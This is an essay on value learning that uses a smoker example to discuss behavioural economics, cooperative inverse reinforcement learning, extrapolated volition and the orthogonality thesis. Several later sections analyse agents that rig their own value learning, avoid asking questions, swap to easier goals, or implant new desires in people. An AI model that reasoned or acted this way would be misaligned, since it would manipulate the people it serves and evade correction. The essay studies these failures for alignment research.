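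The impatient smoker from earlier smokes on 62 percent of days. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and a fixed discount factor infers that smoking is better by 0.5 points, so it brings cigarettes. It also predicts that the smoker would choose smoking more than half the time when deciding a week ahead. The smoker would actually choose it 48 percent of the time, because a week ahead the harm slightly outweighs the pleasure.

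This behavior is evidence against the assumption, but the learner could keep the assumption by supposing that what the smoker wants depends on when they choose. No behavior is evidence against the part of the assumption that people tend to choose what they value rather than avoid it. Neither part implies that smoking is good or bad for anyone. The learner brings cigarettes because its designers also told it to give people what they value.

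Now suppose the smoker says every evening that they shouldn't have smoked. An observer can count how often they say it but can't check whether it reports what they value, because the statement is itself more behavior to interpret. A learner that trusts the statement brings nicotine patches. If there is a fact about what the smoker values, trusting their regret is a factual judgment, like trusting a thermometer, and doesn't require a view about whether they should smoke.

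The claim that calm choices outrank impulsive ones could mean that people understand their options better when they are calm, which is a matter of psychology. It could also mean that people ought to live by their calm choices, which is a value judgment regardless of how well they understand their options in either state.

### What economists count as a mistake

Economists faced the same problem when experiments showed that people often choose inconsistently. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked what price they would sell it back for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, although both groups could leave with either the mug or money. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) agree in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that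 the gap seems irrational, but point out that we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Even calling the two answers inconsistent requires an assumption about what matters. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who wants cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, which nobody objects to. Armstrong concludes that a theory of rationality is mostly a theory of what shouldn't make a difference. In another study that Infante and colleagues describe, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Most of us would say that today's hunger shouldn't affect next week's snack, but we still couldn't say whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the mistake.

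In a later paper, Bernheim warns that economists often reason in a circle. They define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, then identify those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes.

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin try to avoid the circularity by starting with cases where preferences are obvious. In one example, a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a person can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on tails gives them a 45 percent chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on heads gives them a 55 percent chance. They bet on tails. If they like a dollar equally well after either result, they must think that tails has a probability above 55 percent, which is the gambler's fallacy.

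Knowing about this mistake helps an economist interpret other choices. Suppose that after six heads the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since they think tails is more likely, they must prefer blueberries. Kőszegi and Rabin say that such conclusions respect the person's own values, even where their choices differ from those values.

The method still relies on an assumption that we can't test by observing behavior. The person might have no false belief and just enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin dismiss this as a "wacky" preference, and for coins they are surely right. A similar preference would be harder to dismiss in the smokers from an earlier section who bet on their own lung scans, because money might be worth less to someone who is ill. The assumption is safest when nobody cares about the event itself,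 but people care about most of the things a helper needs to know about.

Economists who assume that people never make mistakes still face this problem. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine someone who would enjoy living on a "non-smoking" farm but would feel miserable about having decided to move there. Suppose the farm is worth 10 points to this person if someone else imposes it and 4 if they choose it, while continuing to smoke is worth 6. This person rationally stays at home and smokes, as does a contented smoker who also values smoking at 6 but values the farm at 4 either way. Sending both to the farm would make the first person 4 points better off and the second 2 points worse off. Economists normally rule out the first person by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whether or not someone chose it, but no record of choices could confirm that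 assumption.

### Leaving some choices out

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without hidden preferences. Roughly, they count option A as better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available. If the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from 3 to 5 dollars depending on how one asks, an economist can conclude that the object is worth at least 3 dollars to them and no more than 5. Where choices conflict, they prefer to leave the ranking ambiguous rather than decide which choice was the true one.

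This rule doesn't rank the smoker's options, because the smoker sometimes chooses each of them. To rank them, an economist has to leave out some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel describe two opposing views on which choices to trust. Some people trust choices made in advance, because temptation hasn't yet interfered. Others trust choices made on the spot, because they think people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

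If the smoker were to decide which choices should count, they would have to do so beforehand, so the decision would be one more choice made from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel think that giving it a higher status than the smoker's other choices would be arbitrary.

Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way before they step into the road, but nobody infers that they wanted a car to hit them. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that addictive drugs damage a brain system that forecasts rewards, causing it to malfunction when users see things they associate with the drug. If cigarettes do the same, an economist would have a psychological reason to ignore a purchase that a smoker made after watching a friend light up, and to rely on choices the smoker made at calmer times.

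Bernheim later stressed that this reason depends on specific evidence about addiction and doesn't justify favoring foresight over impulse in general. Economists who speak of "present bias" have already sided with foresight, because the same formula would fit people who are right to live in the moment and make mistakes only when they plan. Bernheim wonders whether economists who always favor the long view are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them, and observes that people tend to regret having worked too hard.

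Calm people may also be the ones who misjudge. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues, who asked people addicted to heroin how much they would pay for a dose of a substitute drug on a particular future occasion. People who currently had enough of the drug offered significantly less than people who were craving it. Kőszegi and Rabin take this to show that even experienced users underestimate cravings they don't feel at the moment. It could also be that the people who were craving the drug overestimated their future cravings. Both explanations concern how well people predict their own cravings, which researchers could find out with more data.

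Bernheim separates judgments about what people want for its own sake from judgments about how to get it. In one of his examples, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears. She is wrong about what is in the box, but not about which fruit she likes. Bernheim argues that economists have found many errors in people's judgments about how to get what they want, but none in their judgments about what they want for its own sake. On this view, a smoker who believes that "light" cigarettes are harmless is making a mistake. An economist may dislike the priorities of a smoker who knows the risks and still thinks cigarettes are worth it, but no research has shown those priorities to be wrong.

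### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues criticize a more ambitious approach, which they call preference purification. Economists who use it try to work out what a person would choose with complete information and perfect attention, reasoning and self-control, and they treat that choice as what the person really wants. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the case for "nudging" people toward better choices, say the aim is to make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues think preference purification in effect assumes that each person is a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell.

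Their example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and what it would do to his health. He may still find neither option better overall, in which case he could take whichever was at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore reveal no underlying preference between cake and fruit.

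The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can learn what Joe prefers without assuming an inner agent. He argued that Joe worries about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, so health must matter more to him than sweets. This argument relies on Joe's stated regret being accurate. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that regret also depends on the situation. Joe regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror. But if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted being short of money while he ate his fruit. We could ask him which situation shows his true self, but his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

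A smoker could be in the same position, regretting the cigarettes every morning and regretting, on a night out, that they left the packet at home. A learner that treats all regret as accurate then has two conflicting reports. If its designers tell it to trust the morning report, they are deciding that the morning regret counts for more, as well as assuming that the smoker is honest.

In one reply to critics of purification, Beck (2023), *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and then needs no inner agent to do the reasoning. This answers the objection that purification assumes an implausible psychology. It seems to help less with Joe, because a clash between two of his attitudes doesn't show which one he should revise.

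Bernheim concedes more, arguing that people have no preexisting overall preference. They weigh the different sides of their experience only when they need to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights can change with the situation. He concludes that economists should defer to well-informed choices and accept that some comparisons have no answer. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) defends the field against Robert Sugden, one of Joe's inventors, who would judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Sugden's standard may suit a government that can leave both cigarettes and patches on sale, but it is less useful to an assistant who has to choose which one to buy.

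Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest account of economists' work. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor may need to tidy up the answers before using them in a formula. Infante and colleagues call this regularizing the data, and they don't object to it as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have found preferences the patient had all along. The designers of a value learner could describe their work in the same way, but they would then have to defend their assumptions as a reasonable way to treat people rather than as discoveries.

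### People disagree about what is rational

Designers could copy the line between mistakes and preferences if everyone drew it in the same place, and for some biases people do largely agree. Hardly anyone argues that the buyers in Ariely and colleagues' anchoring experiments valued paying a price close to their social security number. But a learner that knows the bids are biased still has to decide what an unbiased bid would be, as it did with the mugs.

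People disagree more about risk. In a problem from the French economist Maurice Allais, adapted by the statistician Leonard Savage, they make two choices.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

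Many people take the safer option in Choice 1 and the riskier one in Choice 2. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules this out. Let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth 1 and $2.5 million be worth v. The two choices then require

$$1 > 0.1v + 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1v > 0.11.$$

The first inequality says that 0.1v is less than 0.11, and the second says that it is more.

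In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied what people think of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann report that participants disagreed about which answers were rational. When Slovic and Tversky then gave them arguments for one of the answers, some changed their minds. A learner that relied on these people to label their own mistakes would have received different labels before and after the arguments.

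Savage also gave the popular answers at first, even though they violate the principle on which he had built his own theory. He then redescribed the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so he ignored them. Both choices then came down to whether to give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided that he wouldn't, changed his second answer to match, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to fix the inconsistency. Savage could tell from his theory that his answers conflicted, but he had to consult his own taste to decide which one to change.

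Culture seems to matter as well. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann quote her conclusion that this reflected different cultural ideas of the person rather than differences in information or experience. Her study concerned explanations in general, so it bears less directly on rationality than the Allais problem does. But an explanation often determines what we count as a mistake. If one observer attributes smoking a cigarette to the smoker's character and another attributes it to the company they were in, the first is more likely to conclude that the smoker wanted it.

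Disagreement means that a learner can't take its standard of rationality from people in general, though there could still be a right answer, since people also disagree about matters of fact. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when one person separates another's values from their mistakes, the result also carries information about the first person's culture and personality.

### Values, psychology or common ground

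Two advisers could agree on every fact about the smoker, including the smoker's brain state and ability to predict cravings, and still disagree about what to bring. One would bring patches, on the grounds that a decision made with a clear head deserves more respect, while the other would bring cigarettes because the person with the craving is the one who has to get through the evening. No further experiment would settle this disagreement about how to treat the smoker, so it is hard to deny that the advisers' assumptions include value judgments.

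Economists sometimes make such judgments openly. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral incentive compatibility and empirically informed welfare analysis*, says the forces behind unwise decisions include some preferences that researchers have "judged as normatively irrelevant" and left out of their measure of welfare. People really have these preferences, but the researchers have decided not to count them, just as the FDA had to decide how much of smokers' lost enjoyment to count.

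But most of the assumptions a learner needs aren't like this. The reader of *Normative assumptions* who brought up trading in circles added that we need psychology to say what people do care about. Behavior alone can't establish this, but researchers can also test what a smoker knows about the risks, or look for the damage to the brain's forecasts that Bernheim and Rangel describe. And if Davidson and Lewis were right that a person's wants must mostly make sense of what they do, the assumption that people tend to choose what they want follows from the meaning of "want".

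Some assumptions have such wide support that it is hard to say whom they favor. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, people often fail to pick the cheapest, and even Infante and colleagues are content to call this a mistake. *Behavioral welfare economics* aims for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a principle that people can accept while disagreeing about the most basic questions. Such agreement removes the main reason to worry about built-in values, which is that designers might impose theirs on people who don't share them. The assumption is still a value judgment, though, just as the belief that cruelty is wrong is a value judgment even though nearly everyone holds it.

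Armstrong and Mindermann's word "normative" therefore covers different kinds of assumptions. Ruling out a diner who hates cake and always eats it favors no one's values. Ranking a smoker's calm choices above their impulsive ones may do so, depending on why someone makes that assumption. If they make it because they think craving distorts judgment, they should give it up if calm smokers turn out to be worse than craving ones at predicting how their evenings will go. But if they would keep it whatever the data showed, they are making a claim about how people ought to live, and a helper built on that assumption will bring nicotine patches to some smokers who understand the choice and want the cigarettes.

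## Can an agent start with no values except the aim of learning the right ones?

Designers who don't want to decide such questions for smokers might try to leave them to the helper. They could make it uncertain about its goal and have it learn the goal from evidence. It would start with no view about cigarettes, only the aim of finding out which values are right and acting on them.

An agent does need the aim of learning the right values. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an agent with no motivation would do nothing, and so wouldn't learn. The difficulty is how much the aim of learning the right values already contains.

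### Letting evidence choose the goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave this proposal a mathematical form. The agent considers many candidate utility functions, each of which scores whole histories, and takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid e, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

Here e is what the agent has observed so far, and h is a complete history of its actions and observations. P(h | e, a) is the probability the agent assigns to h if it takes action a, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given h. The agent therefore maximizes an average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, which change as it learns.

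Suppose a smoker buys a packet every morning and says every evening that they wish they could stop. If the designers chose a P(U | h) that treats regret as strong evidence, the helper might be 80 percent sure that the smoker values quitting. By the earlier calculation, a helper should favor quitting above about 61 percent, so it would bring patches. If the designers chose a P(U | h) that gives more weight to purchases, the helper might be only 30 percent sure from the same record, and it would bring cigarettes.

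Observing the smoker for more mornings and evenings won't show which rule is better. Helpers that differ only in this rule make the same forecasts of what the smoker will say and buy, and no observation is labeled with the right utility function. The designers could add a higher rule for using evidence to choose between the two, but they would have to supply that rule as well. Dewey accepts this condition, since his agents can learn any initially unknown utility function so long as their designers provide an idea of what counts as evidence about it.

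According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on the design, the rule also prevents the agent from giving itself an easier goal just by tampering with its own memory, because P(U | h) defines which events may change the utility function. But the designers then have to get that definition right.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example of a very short rule. As Petersen (2020) recounts it in *Machines learning values*, an AI has the goal of realizing the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The AI can study the writer and guess at the contents, and it has little reason to hurt anyone in the meantime, since doing so would probably violate those values. Its designers don't need to know what the values are. They have decided only that the AI should follow the description in the envelope and read it in the ordinary way. A smoker hasn't written their values down,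 so an AI that learns them from the smoker's behavior also needs a way to interpret that behavior.

### A robot that learns from its user

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the person should help with the reading. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward

$$R(s, a^{\mathrm H}, a^{\mathrm R}; \theta),$$

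where s is the state of the world, $a^{\mathrm H}$ and $a^{\mathrm R}$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents what the human values. Only the human knows θ. The robot does well only if the human does, so it has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

Both players start the game knowing the set of possible values for θ and a prior probability distribution over them. If every θ in the set makes a cigarette worth at least half a point, the robot will go on believing that the smoker likes cigarettes, whatever the smoker does to correct it. The game also assumes that θ never changes. It has only one human, so the designers have already decided whether it matters that the smoker's partner can't stand the smoke.

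The robot needs a behavioral model as well. The original version assumed that the human acts rationally. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) showed how to relax this assumption and solve the game much faster. In their larger examples, the human takes some actions to teach the robot, and the robot understands them as lessons. For instance, a smoker might throw away a full packet in front of the robot to show that the robot shouldn't buy another. But a smoker who thought the packet was stale would also throw it away, so the robot has to know whether the action is meant to teach it something.

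The way a person's values fit together is another source of evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) observes that people value many things as means to something more basic, so a machine could infer some of their values from others. If someone wants healthy lungs because they love hiking, they will probably want good knees too. This kind of inference could help a learner with outcomes it has never seen anyone choose, but it depends on people connecting means to ends fairly sensibly, which the smoker who loves hiking may not do.

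In all of these designs, the robot's own aim stays the same. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the cooperative robot as using its latest estimate of the human's reward function as its own. The estimate can change completely, but nothing the robot learns about θ could make it stop serving θ.

### What people would want if they knew more

A robot that acts on a person's present wishes will also act on the mistakes behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested aiming instead at what people would want after certain improvements, such as knowing more. He called this their extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates it with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if they knew what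 was in the refrigerator. Coherent extrapolated volition is the version for a whole population, in which the machine acts on what people's improved wishes have in common.

Arbital lists three improvements: the person would know more facts, would have considered more arguments, and would understand themselves better, perhaps with more self-control. The lemonade case needs only more facts. These may not help a smoker who already knows the risks, so the answer may depend on self-control. Arbital acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. Giving the smoker more self-control favors the resolution to quit over the craving. A designer who agreed with Bernheim that planners can be the ones who err might instead ask what the smoker would want if they worried less about tomorrow.

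The designers must also decide which arguments count. Some things change people's minds without giving them a reason, and Arbital gives the example of spinning patterns that could in effect hack a human brain. A machine that counted every change of mind as an improvement could extrapolate the smoker's values into any values at all. The machine therefore needs a test that separates valid arguments from other influences, and Arbital suggests using conditions that we would endorse.

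Even if people could choose the procedure by asking which one they would endorse after extrapolation, they would need a procedure to start with. A procedure could also pass its own test without being a good one. Arbital mentions the rule of adopting whichever procedure leads to the most paperclips, and that rule would presumably pass. We reject it because we already know that paperclips aren't all that matters.

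Critics add that the result may depend on the person's mood or the order in which they hear the arguments. Defenders answer that the machine should act only where different versions of the process agree, and that several answers could be good even if no single one is right. This reply is reasonable when the choice is between a decent future and a terrible one, but it gives the smoker's helper little guidance if half the versions lead to cigarettes and half to patches.

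None of this makes extrapolation a bad plan. Its designers decide much less than they would by writing "smoking is bad" into the machine. But telling a machine to do what is right isn't yet a design, because "you need to put an actual computable question in there, not a word" (Arbital).

### Steering the answer

An agent that learns its goal while acting on it can also influence what it learns. Armstrong illustrates this with a problem called "Cake or Death", in which an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent considers two goals equally likely, one that gives a point for each cake and one that gives a point for each death. It can ask which goal is right before it acts, and it will believe the answer.

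| How the agent evaluates asking | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| by the values it has now | 1 | 1.5 |
| by the values it will have after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| by the values it will have, when it already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which its divided values score at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In the top row, it also scores the results of asking by those divided values, so a cake is worth only half a point even after it has learned that cakes are what matters. It therefore avoids asking. In the middle row, it scores the results of asking by the values it will have learned. It expects one point half the time and three points the other half, an average of 2, so it asks. In the bottom row, it can predict that the answer will be "cake", which would leave it with one point, so it prefers to stay uncertain and causes the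 deaths.

A good Bayesian can't do this with facts. Someone who knows that tomorrow's newspaper will convince them of something should be convinced today. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values. If C(u) means that u is the correct utility function, then for every action a,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

The agent may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. This requirement must also hold given any fact the agent might learn, or the agent may still avoid learning which values are right. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether its choice is between three cakes and one death or between one cake and three deaths, and it expects to hear that whichever is harder to make is right. On average this news favors neither cakes nor deaths, but hearing it would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent avoids it. Armstrong says that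 it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the stricter requirement, or whether the requirement would be useful.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem through the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. Banking would earn the child 10 points if banking is the right goal, and medicine would earn 1 point if medicine is. The parent's answer determines which goal is right. How much the child can manipulate the outcome by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

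| What the parents would say | Type of learning | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| the same thing, but the child doesn't know what | uninfluenceable | find out, by asking either parent |
| "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently of each other | unriggable but influenceable | choose whose answer will count, but not favor banking on average |
| the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | riggable | choose a goal, by choosing whom to ask |

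Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Learning is unriggable if no action changes the average of the reward functions the agent expects to end up with. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but an unriggable learner can still swap its aim for an easier one. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and its aim is to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to have the aim of losing instead, and it does so because losing at chess is much easier than winning. This isn't rigging, because the agent has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it makes the swap.

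A learner that can rig the outcome may choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points for becoming a banker is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. Yet asking the father would score one point higher if we judged both choices by the banker goal, and also if we judged both by the doctor goal.

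Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated robots on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The robot could predict this, but until it asked, it counted each career as half right, so it went straight for the money without asking. It scored 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it, when it could have scored 0.9 by that goal.

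The proposed remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. An agent that has to follow what someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If it has to follow what someone *would have* written had nobody switched it on, forging a message doesn't help it. This makes any learning process impossible for the agent to influence, but it doesn't make the goal a good one, since the person might have written "buy as many cigarettes as possible". It also requires the designers to define "someone", "written" and "switched on" in advance.

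Armstrong's earlier paper offers a way around the requirement that the agent never steer its values, which is to compensate the agent for changing its goal. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps its present goal and 3 if it adopts a new one. When it changes goals, it receives the missing 7 points, so it has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. Armstrong notes that such an agent would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. The designers still have to specify which signals may change its goal, and he describes ensuring that it ends up with human-friendly values as the "much bigger" part of the challenge.

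### Changing the person

The helper could also change what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding the person's reward function, and their examples range from manipulative advertisements to coercive brain surgery. In their model, the helper chooses once, at the start, whether to leave the person alone or implant a new reward function, which the person will then pursue perfectly.

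The person's behavior after an implant has two explanations. They may still value what they valued before and now act against it, or they may be someone whose values become whatever anybody implants. A learner that assumes people are always rational would reach the second explanation, absurd as it sounds.

Suppose a person left alone will earn 60 points, the most their original reward allows. The helper considers implanting a love of counting spoons, which is very easy to satisfy. The person would then earn 100 points by the implanted reward and, because counting spoons takes little of the day, still earn 59.8 by the original one. The helper gives the absurd explanation a probability of 1 percent.

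| | Original reward is right (99%) | Implanted reward is right once implanted (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Implant a love of spoons | 59.8 | 100 | 60.2 |

The helper implants the love of spoons even though it is 99 percent sure that this will leave the person worse off. It would not do so if the remaining 1 percent were reduced to 0.1 percent, since the break-even point is about 0.5 percent. But the helper can search through every reward it might implant for one that is even easier to satisfy, or that interferes less with the original. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs a small probability.

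Making the learning uninfluenceable wouldn't prevent this, because the helper is changing the person to suit one of its existing hypotheses, not rigging what it learns. The probabilities remain at 99 and 1 percent whatever it does.

A better account of the original reward might stop the helper from using the implant, since most people would hate the idea of someone rewriting their desires. If the original reward subtracts 5 points for this, the implant scores only 54.8 by that reward and about 55.3 on average, so the helper leaves the person alone. The designers could also rule out the absurd explanation from the start, but that would be a normative assumption, because the person's behavior fits both explanations.

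The case for interfering is stronger when the person isn't rational. Say the smoker wants to quit but, left alone, will smoke every day and lose 7 of the 60 points. The helper can gain all 7 by implanting the smoker's own reward function and the ability to pursue it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if people are irrational, the robot that best serves their preferences will take charge of them.

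They define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their behavior leads to high regret. By this definition, leaving the smoker alone also counts as overriding, because the helper could have made them rational but didn't. They admit that their model doesn't yet account for mental integrity or self-determination. Some smokers might welcome the treatment, but a helper that ignores how the change comes about can't distinguish them from those who would want to quit by themselves or not at all.

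### Intelligence and the choice of standard

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, holds that intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, can vary independently. This challenges some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right values for itself. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* states the thesis more carefully, as the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. This version excludes goals that concern the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

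An agent whose only aim is to have correct values looks like a counterexample to the claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals. It starts without a view about anything in particular, and the better it reasons, the closer it should get to the right answer, so two such agents would eventually agree.

The usual answer is that the aim "have correct values" already contains a standard of correctness. In Petersen's version of the argument, a system learns by measuring how far it is from where it should be. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen because keeping the queen tends to win games, and it will sacrifice the queen if that wins. If a machine revises a supposedly final goal in the same way, it must be measuring that goal against something else, which is its real final goal. Bostrom accepts this about the value learner he favors. He describes its goal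 as fixed, and the machine learns only what that goal is.

So an agent that seeks correct values already has a goal, and designers could build other agents just as intelligent with a different standard of correctness. One might count values as correct if smokers would endorse them after a calm week, another if they match what most smokers do, and a third if they lead to more paperclips. Even if each learned flawlessly by its own standard, the first would bring a smoker nicotine patches, the second cigarettes, and the third paperclips. Armstrong points out that anyone who denies such agents are possible has to claim that a society with vast resources and a million years to try could never build one.

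On another view, people revise even their deepest aims for reasons, without consulting a fixed standard. Petersen gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who starts *A Christmas Carol* hoarding money and ends it spreading good cheer. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness, that aim was so vague that much of what he learned was what he wanted, rather than how to get it. Some philosophers think much of our reasoning about ends consists of making vague ends more specific in this way.

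On this view, any belief or aim can be revised to fit the others. Someone who sees a tiny flying elephant may decide that their eyes are at fault or, if they are visiting a secret genetics laboratory, that such elephants exist. The philosopher John Dewey took a similar approach to ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he replaced the search for an ultimate end with a search for a method of improving our value judgments. Decision theory has mostly treated values as fixed and only facts as uncertain. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) sets out to relax that assumption.

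The first argument is correct that the designers have to put something in. Petersen, who favors revisable aims, grants that overall coherence might be the fixed goal of an agent that revises everything else, but also that coherence alone isn't enough, because the agent needs some wants to make coherent. A machine that starts out wanting paperclips could have beliefs and aims that fit together very well.

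But calling whatever guides an agent's revisions its "real final goal" can become an empty description. Any behavior maximizes some reward function, even that of the robot that only twitches, and any history of changing one's mind can be described as serving some hidden standard. If Scrooge's fixed goal was compatible with both hoarding and generosity, we could predict very little about his behavior from knowing that he had it. A standard that the agent can question is also different from a goal that it can't.

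That difference doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't require goals to be fixed. The thesis holds if equally intelligent agents could start with different aims and different ways of revising them, and end up with different values. To refute it, someone would have to show that good reasoning leads all such agents to the same values. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued for something close to this, that every agent is committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. The existence of moral facts wouldn't be enough to refute the thesis. According to Arbital, there is a fact about what is right, but a machine devoted to paperclips makes no mistake in reasoning when it ignores that fact.

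If the designers wrongly decided that only purchases are evidence of what the smoker values, a helper with a fixed standard will bring cigarettes for as long as the smoker buys them, whatever the smoker says. A helper that can revise its standard might do so when the smoker objects. It might also revise it toward whatever is easiest to satisfy, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing". Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the smoker's objections can change the helper's standard, the helper can change that standard itself by influencing what the smoker objects to.
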